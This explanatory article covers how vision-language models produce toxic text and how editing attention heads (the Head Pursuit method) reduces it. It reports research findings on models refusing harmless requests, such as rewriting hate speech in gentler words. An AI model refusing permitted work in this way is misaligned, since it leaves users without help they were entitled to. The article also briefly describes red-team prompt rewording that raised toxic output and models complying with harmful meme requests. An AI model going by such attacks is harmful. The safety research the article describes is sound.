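# Reducing toxic output from vision-language models by editing attention heads and other internal components

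## Vision-language models, attention heads and toxic output

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Their output is sometimes toxic, which here means hateful, insulting, obscene or threatening. Developers mostly address this by adjusting the training data, training the model further on good answers, or filtering its inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead look inside the trained model for the few components that contribute most to toxic output, especially attention heads, and weaken, reverse or redirect them while the model runs.

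### From an image to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple design that later open models broadly follow. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what is unusual about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a minivan.

The photograph goes first to an image encoder. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that its developers had already trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder $g$ divides the image $X_v$ into a grid of patches and returns a feature vector for each, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with word embeddings, which have a different length. A projection matrix $W$ therefore converts them:

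$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Each vector in $H_v$ is a visual token, with the same length as the embedding of a text token (a word or a piece of one). The language model, here Vicuna, receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. It produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projection matrix, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained the projection matrix and language model together, using 158,000 instruction-response examples for the chatbot version. The part of LLaVA that writes the answer is therefore a text-only chatbot with some extra training, and whatever tendency it already had to write toxic text came with it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) likewise attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour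 to the instruction training and little to the architecture.

A later version, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. At that size the encoder produces a 24 by 24 grid, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), so a ten-word question reaches the language model alongside 576 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has the same three modules, but it also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the internal vectors of the first three language-model layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The image therefore enters at several points, but after those early layers visual and textual information still share the same vectors.

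### What a head adds

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each contain a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). For every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ compactly:

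$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Here $a_t^{\ell j}$ is the vector that head $j$ adds and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the vector that the MLP layer adds.

A head arrives at its vector in three steps. It computes a value vector $W_V h_i$ from the stream at each position $i$ up to the current one. It mixes these value vectors using attention weights $A_{t,i}$, which sum to one; a weight is large when a query vector computed at position $t$ matches a key vector computed at position $i$. An output matrix $W_O$ then brings the mixture back to the full width of the stream. Leaving out normalisation, and dropping the layer and head labels:

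$$a_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_V h_i$$

An attention head copies information between positions. In the ironing example, a head might copy information from the visual tokens that cover the ironing board to the position where the answer begins.

Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the resulting vectors. Edits to heads depend on this, because it lets a researcher remove or reverse one head's vector without changing the others in that layer.

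An MLP layer does not move information between positions. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream at one position, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) cites evidence that attention and MLP layers both promote particular tokens through what they write to the stream, so searching only the heads may miss part of what produces a toxic word.

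After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. It has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$. Because the stream is a sum, a head at the current position contributes $u_w \cdot a_t$ to the score of $w$, up to a final normalisation. If a head's vector points along the rows for slurs, it makes slurs more likely. Setting that vector to zero subtracts $u_w \cdot a_t$ from the score, and reversing its sign subtracts twice as much.

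That is only the direct effect. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream, so the sum alone does not give the full effect of an edit. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) make the same point about sign reversal in *Head Pursuit*, a study of heads that specialise in particular concepts.

Mistral-7B, the text-only model in which Basile and colleagues measured toxicity, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, so they give 8 heads as 0.8% of the total. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B also has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 36 layers of 32 heads for Qwen3-VL-8B, or 1,152 heads. None of these counts includes heads in the image encoder.

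### Writing, recognising and refusing

A component can affect toxic output in different ways. It may promote toxic words, meaning that its vector raises their scores. It may detect harmful requests, meaning that its output differs between harmful and harmless ones. Or it may help produce a refusal by making an opening such as "I'm sorry" more likely. The behaviour of whole models gives good reason to doubt that these jobs belong to a single "safety" faculty, so finding the components for one job may not identify those for the others.

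A vision-language model can fail to recognize a hazard even when it is able to respond safely to it. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests models on hazards that an image only implies. GPT-5.1 failed on 34.5% of the cases, but the failure rate fell to 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the queries to make the malicious intent explicit.

Models can also refuse harmless requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines text-only models asked to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. The models sometimes refused, and for almost every model, the refused inputs were more toxic than the average for their dataset. Toxic words in a prompt seem to make models more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless.

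Refusal also does not carry over reliably from one task to another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with harmful instructions to locate something in it. All five models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused less often when asked to locate something.

Toxic output is also distinct from harmful compliance. Toxic output is text that is itself hateful, insulting, obscene or threatening, such as an obscene caption written in response to an innocuous request to describe a photograph. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have refused, such as a request for burglary instructions, even if the answer is polite. An edit that suppresses slurs may not stop the model from giving burglary instructions, and an edit that strengthens refusal may not prevent the obscene caption,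 because the model has no reason to refuse a request for a caption.

Some benchmarks measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how toxic its output is. *MLA-Trust* (2025), which tests multimodal agents, includes a task that asks for harmful tweets. GPT-4-turbo did best on both measures. It refused only 47% of the requests, but its output scored as fairly mild, with a toxicity score of 0.10.

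### How often models write toxic text

The first systematic measurements date from 2023. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *ToViLaG*, collected 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody images and had eight image-to-text models, one of them in two versions, write ten captions for each. They scored the captions with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Their simplest measure, toxicity probability, is the share of images for which at least one caption scores above a threshold, usually 0.5:

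$$TP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\max_{k} P(y_{i,k}) > 0.5\right)$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th caption for image $i$ and $P$ is its toxicity score. BLIP2 reached 40.4%, BLIP 32.5% and LLaVA 29.3%. OFA stood at 3.4% and CLIP-ViL at 0.7%. Wang and colleagues put the gap down mainly to training data, since the models with low figures had learned from small, clean collections and the others from large amounts of material off the web. They also found that toxicity rose with model size.

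These percentages count an image once whether one or all ten of its captions are toxic, so with BLIP2's figure of 40%, the share of toxic captions could be anywhere from 4% to 40%. Sampling more captions per image would raise the figure without any change in the model. Wang and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed a second metric, WInToRe, which averages over many thresholds, counts every caption and takes the toxicity of the input into account. One of the words they mark as toxic is "naked", which may simply be accurate in a caption for a pornographic picture.

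Wang and colleagues then trained a small extra layer behind the image encoder to remove information that predicts toxicity. In the large version of BLIP, toxicity probability fell from 34.6% to 5.2%, while ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference captions, dropped from 42.0 to 25.4. Two human annotators who compared 50 outputs saw no loss of quality. Banning a list of bad words had reduced toxicity only to 26.7%, so much of the output that Perspective flagged must have contained none of the listed words.

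The models in ToViLaG only wrote captions. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user supplies a hateful meme and wants hateful text based on it. They collected 39 such memes, including antisemitic caricatures and racist versions of Pepe the Frog, and first asked seven open models questions about them. The models explained the memes fairly well and could identify the hate speech in them. They also answered every question, sometimes describing a meme as playful humour.

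The researchers kept four models for the generation tests: LLaVA and ShareGPT4V, each in 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They asked each model for hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on a meme, and collected 100 responses for every combination of meme, model and task. With plain prompts, about 40% of the hate-speech responses scored above 0.7 for toxicity on Perspective, as did roughly 10% of the jokes and slogans. The researchers then had GPT-4 reword the prompts over ten rounds, keeping the most toxic variant each time. With these prompts, more than 60% of LLaVA 7B's hate-speech responses scored above 0.7.

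No model refused more than 28% of the plain hate-speech requests on average, and none refused any request for a joke or slogan. But Ma and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it began with "I am sorry, but", and a low refusal rate by that count did not always mean highly toxic output. LLaVA 13B refused only 27% of the time, yet it hardly ever wrote hate speech that scored above 0.7. It often pointed out the harm in the request instead, which did not count as a refusal.

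Those models are now old. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) extends the approach to 50,430 test cases that pair real memes with harmful and benign instructions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tests more recent commercial systems with 726 prompts written by professional red teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it). Half of the prompts are text-only and half include an image. Human annotators rated the harmfulness of each response. On the prompts with images, the attacks succeeded against Pixtral Large in 50% of cases, Qwen Omni in 35%, GPT-5 in 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%. The prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, so these rates mainly measure compliance with harmful requests. Ford and colleagues caution that the lowest category of their scale includes both refusals and harmless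 answers, and they argue that researchers should count refusals separately.

Images made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that study, and Pixtral Large did worse on text alone, at 60%. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested toxic wording more directly, by having models continue 80 highly toxic text prompts alongside a blank, unrelated or related video. Related video, however, made the output of many models markedly worse, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B scoring only 35.4% on a scale where higher is safer. Claude 4 Sonnet scored high in every condition. Other experiments on open models also find that an image can weaken refusal.

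### The edits and the scores

All these edits require access to a model's internals, so the experiments use open models. Most of the edits use one of four operations. In the table, $a$ is the vector that a head or neuron normally adds to the residual stream.

| Edit | What the researcher does | Change in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero | $-a$ |
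| Sign inversion | Multiplies the contribution by minus one | $-2a$ |
| Damping | Multiplies the contribution by a factor $\alpha$ between zero and one | $-(1-\alpha)a$ |
| Steering vector | Adds a fixed direction $v$ with strength $\lambda$ | $+\lambda v$ |

Researchers test an edit by scoring the edited model's output. One way is to use a toxicity classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Perspective API is the usual choice, though Basile and colleagues used a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. All such classifiers make mistakes. Another way is to count the words in the output that appear on a list of toxic words. Basile and colleagues counted different words from those they had used to choose heads, because otherwise the count might only have confirmed the choice.

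Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe. Some papers reverse the scale. *SafeRI* (2026), for example, subtracts the rate from 100 so that a higher number means a safer model. The judges may be people or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to label each answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, with instructions to count an empty result, or a box drawn only around an obviously irrelevant object, as a refusal to locate something.

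Classifiers and keyword counts measure the wording of a model's output, whereas an attack success rate normally measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. If an edit lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 10%, the model is answering fewer harmful requests, but its captions for violent photographs may be as obscene as before.

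## Head Pursuit: reversing the heads that write toxic words

Head Pursuit finds the attention heads that contribute most to a chosen kind of word, such as colours, country names or insults, and reverses or amplifies that contribution. Basile and colleagues start from a list of words and rank every head in the language model by how much of the head's output those words can account for. They then multiply the output of the top few heads by minus one while the model runs. The method requires no training of the model or of a separate probe, and all the experiments ran on a single graphics processor.

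Basile and colleagues tested the method on toxic text in Mistral-7B, a text-only model, and on captioning and image classification in four vision-language models. They did not measure toxicity in the vision-language models.

### From a word list to a ranking of heads

The researchers first run the model on $n$ prompts and record the vectors that a head adds to the residual stream. The head adds one vector at every token position, so they average the vectors over the positions in the prompt, or over the visual tokens when the input is an image. The averages form a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ with one row per prompt and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream.

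The second step is to choose a dictionary of directions. Basile and colleagues take the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the word list and call the result $\mathbf{D}$. They then look for coefficients $\mathbf{W}$ that rebuild the head's outputs from those rows:

$$\mathbf{H} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$$

If the approximation is good, most of what the head writes consists of words on the list.

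To find the coefficients they use Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), an algorithm from signal processing that picks rows one at a time. It keeps track of the part of $\mathbf{H}$ that the chosen rows have not yet explained, $\mathbf{R}^t$, which at the start is $\mathbf{H}$ itself. (Signal processing calls this the residual; it has nothing to do with the residual stream.) In round $t$ the algorithm picks the row that matches the unexplained part best:

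$$p^t = \arg\max_j \left\| \mathbf{D}[j]\, {\mathbf{R}^t}^{\top} \right\|_1$$

The product $\mathbf{D}[j]\,{\mathbf{R}^t}^{\top}$ is a list of $n$ dot products, one for each prompt, and the norm adds up their absolute values. A word can therefore get the largest norm by matching the head's output on many prompts, or by matching it very strongly on a few.

The algorithm adds the new row to the set of chosen rows, $\mathbb{S}^{t+1}$, and refits the coefficients of all of them by least squares:

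$$\mathbf{W}^t = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \left\| \mathbf{H} - \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{D}[\mathbb{S}^{t+1}] \right\|_F, \qquad \mathbf{R}^{t+1} = \mathbf{H} - \mathbf{W}^t\,\mathbf{D}[\mathbb{S}^{t+1}]$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The pseudocode in the original paper refits on the set from before the new row was added, which would be empty in the first round. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, corrects the index.

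Refitting matters because word directions overlap. For example, the rows for "idiot" and "idiots" probably point in similar directions. After a least-squares fit, the unexplained part is perpendicular to every row already chosen, so once "idiot" is chosen, little is left for "idiots" to match, and the next pick tends to be a different kind of word.

Basile and colleagues typically run 50 rounds. They then score each head by the fraction of its variance that the chosen rows explain. They describe this fraction in words only; if variance means squared length, with no mean subtracted, it is

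$$1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{R}\|_F^2}{\|\mathbf{H}\|_F^2}$$

with $\mathbf{R}$ the part still unexplained after the last round. The heads with the highest fractions are the ones they edit.

### A small example

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the list has two words, with directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Head A outputs $(3,0,1)$ on one prompt and $(2,1,0)$ on another. In the first round, word one scores $|3|+|2|=5$ and word two scores $|0|+|1|=1$, so the algorithm picks word one. Its best coefficients are 3 and 2, which leaves $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ unexplained. In the second round, the algorithm picks word two, with coefficients 0 and 1, and only the $(0,0,1)$ from the first prompt remains. The total squared length is $9+1+4+1=15$ for Head A's outputs and 1 for the remainder, so the two words explain $14/15$ of the head's output, or 93%.

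Head B outputs $(0,1,3)$ and $(1,0,2)$, which also have a total squared length of 15. Once both words are in the set, $(0,0,3)$ and $(0,0,2)$ remain, with a total squared length of 13, so the words explain $2/15$, or 13%. Head B writes as much to the stream as head A does, but mostly in a direction that the list does not cover, so Head Pursuit would select head A.

Inverting head A turns $(3,0,1)$ into $(-3,0,-1)$. The head's direct contribution to the score of word one goes from 3 to −3, ignoring normalisation. The third coordinate also changes sign, so the edit reverses whatever head A was writing there that was unrelated to the list.

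The ranking does not distinguish heads that promote the listed words from heads that suppress them, because SOMP adds up absolute values and the final score uses squares. A head that outputs $(-3,0,1)$ and $(-2,-1,0)$ would also get $14/15$, although it makes the listed words less likely and inverting it would make them more likely. Heads that suppress words do exist, and Basile and colleagues cite earlier work on heads that suppress repetition. In their experiments, inverting the selected heads usually makes the listed words rarer and amplifying them makes the words more common, so the heads that promote these words seem to outweigh any that suppress them.

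The ranking uses each head's average output while the model reads the prompt, but a head directly affects the next word only through its output at the last position. Only the edit can test whether the top-ranked heads control the words in the answer.

### The Logit Lens

Head Pursuit builds on an older tool called the Logit Lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The idea is to take a vector from the middle of a model and decode it as if it had come out of the last layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for such lenses, which for the Logit Lens reduces to

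$$Q(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \eta(h)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the internal vector, $\eta$ is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens give a rough idea of what the vector would make the model write.

With one prompt and one round, SOMP picks the row that has the largest dot product with the head's output. The Logit Lens finds its top token the same way, apart from the normalisation and the sign. Head Pursuit extends this method to many prompts at once and many words per head.

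Basile and colleagues compared SOMP with the Logit Lens on heads in Mistral-7B, using questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and the whole unembedding matrix as the dictionary. For head 20 in layer 24, SOMP picked "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The Logit Lens handles one prompt at a time, so they took its top five tokens for each question and kept the five most frequent. For the same head, these were "American" (twice), "Americans", "California" and "America". For head 28 in layer 30, SOMP returned four digits and the word "five", while the Logit Lens returned two digits, two copies of "u" and an "n". This repetition is expected because the Logit Lens never removes what a chosen token already explains.

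The researchers also use the Logit Lens as a baseline for choosing heads. They score each head by averaging the scores that the lens gives to the words on the list, then invert the highest-scoring heads. This baseline does take sign into account, so it should avoid heads that suppress the words.

Both methods select heads by reading them, but a head that is easy to read may not be a good place to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses for MLP layers and the residual stream as well as for attention. They found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is most visible are not always the parts where an edit works best. In their case studies, including one on toxicity, the most effective edits were outside the attention heads.

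### A first test on country names

Before turning to toxicity, Basile and colleagues tested the method on country names, which have a clear word list and make up over 6% of the answers in the TriviaQA test set. They used the list to select heads in Mistral-7B, inverted those heads, and had the model answer each question in one to three words. They scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones.

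Once eight heads were inverted, the model did noticeably worse on questions whose answer was a country. Its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Some decline is expected, because a question about a river or a war may depend on knowledge of countries even if its answer isn't a country. Inverting random heads had little effect. Inverting the heads picked by the Logit Lens hurt performance on both groups of questions equally, so those heads mattered for answering trivia questions but not for countries in particular.

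In this test the researchers chose the heads using training questions and measured the effect on separate test questions. It is less clear whether the toxicity test also used separate data for choosing the heads and measuring the effect.

### Toxic text in Mistral-7B

The toxicity test used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model trained to follow instructions, and two sets of prompts. For RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), the model had to continue text from the web. Basile and colleagues added an instruction to complete the text without saying "anything nice", so the RTP results reflect a model told to be unpleasant. Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) contains prompts that its creators wrote to draw harmful responses from chatbots, and the model received these unchanged.

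No complete list of toxic words exists, so the researchers made their own from Mistral's responses. They asked another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to list the words that made each response harmful. One example in their instructions marks "failure", "garbage" and "wasted" as harmful alongside cruder insults, so the list may well contain ordinary words that are toxic only in context. They used some of the words to select heads and held out others for scoring.

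They then inverted the top 8, 16 or 32 heads (32 is about 3% of the total). They scored the responses with the RoBERTa classifier and by counting the held-back words. As a control, they inverted ten random sets of heads. Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but shared none with it. In the table, 1.00 is the unedited model's level, and the figures for random heads are medians.

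| Prompts | Heads inverted | Toxic responses: Head Pursuit | Logit Lens | Random | Toxic keywords: Head Pursuit | Logit Lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
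| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 |

Inverting 32 heads reduced toxic responses by about a third on RTP and by half on TET, a large effect for such a small edit. Keywords that weren't used to select the heads also appeared less often, which suggests that the heads encode something broader than the listed words. On RTP, though, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 16 heads. Basile and colleagues report the counts only relative to the unedited model, so it is unclear how many toxic responses remained.

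After the smallest edit, which reversed 8 heads, the classifier flagged 17% fewer of Mistral's responses to RTP prompts, but the held-back toxic words were exactly as common as before. Perhaps fewer responses contained these words but those that did contained more of them, or perhaps the classifier was detecting something else.

Head Pursuit's advantage over the Logit Lens is smaller than the country test might suggest. The advantage is substantial on TET with 32 heads, where toxic responses fell to 0.49 with Head Pursuit and 0.68 with the Logit Lens. But with 8 heads on TET, the Logit Lens did slightly better on the classifier, and with 16 or 32 heads, the two methods have almost the same keyword counts on TET. Each figure comes from one set of heads and has no error bar, so the small differences mean little. Most of the benefit on TET keywords seems to come from choosing heads related to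 toxic words, whichever method is used to choose them.

Random heads, by contrast, never reduced median toxicity by more than about 5%, and on RTP they tended to raise it. (For 16 random heads on RTP, the keyword results list a median of 1.13 but an interquartile range of 1.03 to 1.12, so one of these figures must be a misprint.) Maiorca suggests that toxicity rose because the random sets exclude the toxic heads by design, so inverting them disrupts heads that are not toxic and may leave the toxic ones with relatively more influence. This explanation is a guess. Random heads are not the most demanding comparison, but the results do rule out the idea that inverting any 32 heads makes Mistral less toxic.

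The toxicity figures may overstate how well the method works on new prompts if the same prompts were used to select the heads and to measure the effect. Basile and colleagues state that the selection and test questions were strictly separate in the country test, but for the toxicity test they state only that the keywords were separate. They took the toxic words from Mistral's responses to the same two datasets on which they measured the effect, and they do not report testing whether heads chosen on one dataset reduce toxicity on the other.

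Basile and colleagues also did not measure whether the edited Mistral still wrote coherent text. Incoherent text usually scores as less toxic, so a lower toxicity count could mean that the edit damaged the model's writing. Inverting the same number of random heads did not reduce toxicity, which is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that inverting any heads would lower the count by making the text incoherent. But the selected heads may matter more for coherence than random heads do.

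*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), another study of text-only models, shows why the check is worth making. It reports perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, before and after several kinds of edit. A sharp rise often means that the text has become incoherent. When the researchers switched off selected MLP components in Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity on one dataset rose from 13 to 135. Edits to attention changed perplexity much less. Switching off attention components in the same model moved it from 12.0 to 11.4 on that dataset and from 8.6 to 10.2 on RTP, and the worst result for any attention edit was a rise from 12.9 to 20.2 in Gemma 2B. This is mildly encouraging for Head Pursuit, which also edits attention, but sign inversion is a stronger edit than switching components off or damping them, as this study did.

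### Captions without colours, feelings or numbers

In their vision-language experiments, Basile and colleagues did check output quality. They mainly used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and edited only heads in its language model. They asked for one-sentence captions of photographs from Flickr30k, a standard captioning dataset, and tried to remove or add words for colours, sentiments (such as "happy" or "smile") and quantities.

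Head Pursuit selected the heads by running SOMP on each head's output at the visual tokens, with a separate word list for each concept. It multiplied the selected heads by −1 to suppress a concept, as before, and by 5 to enhance it. It counted the relevant words in the captions and measured quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches human-written captions of the same picture. All figures below are relative to the unedited model.

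| Concept | Heads | Words left after inversion | CIDEr | Words left: Logit Lens heads | Words left: random heads | Words after enhancement | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 4.13 | 0.93 |
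| Sentiments | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

These effects are much stronger than those on toxicity. Inverting eight heads, fewer than 1% of the total, removed 90% of the sentiment words with almost no loss of caption quality. Head Pursuit also clearly outperformed the Logit Lens here, since inverting the heads selected by the Logit Lens left sentiment and quantity words at least as common as before.

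In two example captions, the edits were close to precise. Inverting 16 colour heads removed only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." Amplifying 16 sentiment heads changed a caption describing a young woman with long brown hair and a smile to "A happy girl with long hair and a big smile."

Inverting 16 quantity heads changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check," which is fluent but wrong. Amplifying the same heads changed a caption about two women walking dogs to one about three people walking two dogs. A caption can omit a colour and still be true, but the number of people is often part of its meaning, and the edit can change that number along with the wording. The drop in CIDEr to 0.83 reflects some of this damage, but CIDEr is a crude guide because it also penalises a caption for omitting a colour that appears in the human-written reference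 captions.

Toxic words might behave like either. Removing an expletive usually leaves a sentence's meaning intact, but removing "blood" from a description of a crime scene might make the description false or too vague to be useful.

#### Other vision-language models

The results for LLaVA-NeXT-13B look similar. Inverting 16 heads cut colour words to 0.09 of their former frequency, with CIDEr at 0.97. Google's Gemma3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B were more sensitive to editing. In both, editing 8 heads usually worked better than 16 or 32, which Basile and colleagues attribute to these models having fewer heads. The researchers left out settings in which editing the selected heads pushed CIDEr below half its original value, including the 16-head and 32-head edits for sentiment in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

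In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 random heads as a control cut colour words to 0.27, a bigger reduction than Head Pursuit achieved in that model with any number of heads. But CIDEr fell to 0.25, so the captions had largely stopped describing the pictures. Inverting the 32 heads that Head Pursuit selected left colour words at 1.06 and CIDEr at 0.68. Counting only colour words would therefore have made random heads look like the best choice. The toxicity test on Mistral had no measure that could have detected this kind of failure.

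Word lists also caused a problem with Gemma3-12B. The unembedding matrix has a row for each token, and a model may split a long or rare word into several tokens, some of them single letters. With the full list of sentiment words, SOMP was liable to select heads that specialise in writing individual letters, so for this model the researchers kept only the words that form a single token. A list of slurs and misspelt obscenities could easily cause the same problem.

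### Classifying images, and heads that serve several tasks

Basile and colleagues also asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B to classify images in six datasets by answering with exactly one name from a list of classes. They selected heads using the class names as the word list, inverted those heads, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right name exactly.

Inverting 32 heads cut accuracy to between 0.03 and 0.58 of its original level, depending on the dataset. Traffic signs were the most sensitive, with accuracy falling to 0.01 after only 8 heads were inverted. The texture dataset was affected least and lost almost no accuracy until more than 16 heads were inverted. When 32 random heads were inverted instead, median accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 1.02 of the original level.

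When the researchers inverted 32 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-13B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 0.00, but the model may still have had the information it needed to identify them. Guessing among ten digits would be right about one time in ten, so a score of zero means that the model either had stopped giving valid answers or was being pushed away from the right one. Sign inversion could plausibly cause the latter, because it lowers the score of the correct word below what it would be without the head. Similarly, a model that no longer writes a slur may still represent the idea behind it.

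The researchers then compared the heads selected for the six datasets using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The two digit datasets, one of handwriting and one of house numbers, shared seven of their top eight heads, a similarity of 0.78. Two datasets of aerial and satellite images had a similarity of 0.45, and most other pairs shared no heads. Edits made for one dataset affected another more when their selected heads overlapped. Inverting the 32 heads selected for house numbers cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 0.15, almost as low as the 0.12 from inverting the heads selected for handwritten digits, but left accuracy on aerial images at 0.92.

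Traffic signs fit this pattern less well. Basile and colleagues noticed that heads selected for digits also hurt the classification of traffic signs, and suggested that this is because speed-limit signs contain numbers. The results with 8 heads support this explanation. With 32 heads, the house-number heads cut traffic-sign accuracy to 0.16, but heads selected for the two sets of aerial and satellite images, which have no particular connection with numerals, cut it to 0.17 and 0.27. A quarter of the random 32-head sets also cut it to about 0.50 or less, so traffic-sign classification may simply be easy to disrupt.

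If the same head can serve two digit datasets, a head selected with a list of insults might also serve sentiment, emphasis or informal speech in general. Editing it to remove insults could then make a model's descriptions of anger or grief less vivid. Basile and colleagues do not report how far the toxic heads overlap with the sentiment heads, or how the edited Mistral performs on other tasks.

### The test that is missing

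Inverting heads made a text-only model less toxic and removed chosen words from the captions of vision-language models. The experiments don't show whether it also makes vision-language models less toxic.

The gap would be fairly easy to close because the two models are closely related. The version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B that Basile and colleagues list has Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its language model, the same version of Mistral in which they measured toxicity. Hugging Face's description of that LLaVA version, *LLaVa-Next, leveraging mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as LLM*, confirms this, as does the LLaVA developers' original description. Each head in Mistral therefore has a counterpart in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. A researcher could invert the same 32 heads in the vision-language model, have it caption violent or pornographic images, and score the captions for toxicity. The researcher could also have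 it caption ordinary Flickr30k photographs to check quality.

The edit might carry over to vision-language models, because heads probably keep much of their function when developers train a language model further on images, though that training may change some of them. In the toxicity test, Mistral responded to hostile text. A vision-language model may instead write something obscene because of what is in a picture, and different heads may then be responsible.

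No study appears to have run this test as of early December 2026. Maiorca's thesis repeats the experiments and offers the explanation for the random heads, but adds no toxicity test with images. Other work from 2026 on toxic heads is also limited to text. For example, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal score to choose heads in language models.

The success with captions can't replace a test on toxicity, because colour is an unusually easy concept. Nearly every mention of a colour uses a colour word, so a short list covers it. Toxicity is harder to capture in a list. In the ToViLaG experiments, banning a list of bad words removed only a small part of BLIP's toxic output. A sentence can demean a group of people in ordinary words, and heads that write slurs may contribute little to such sentences.

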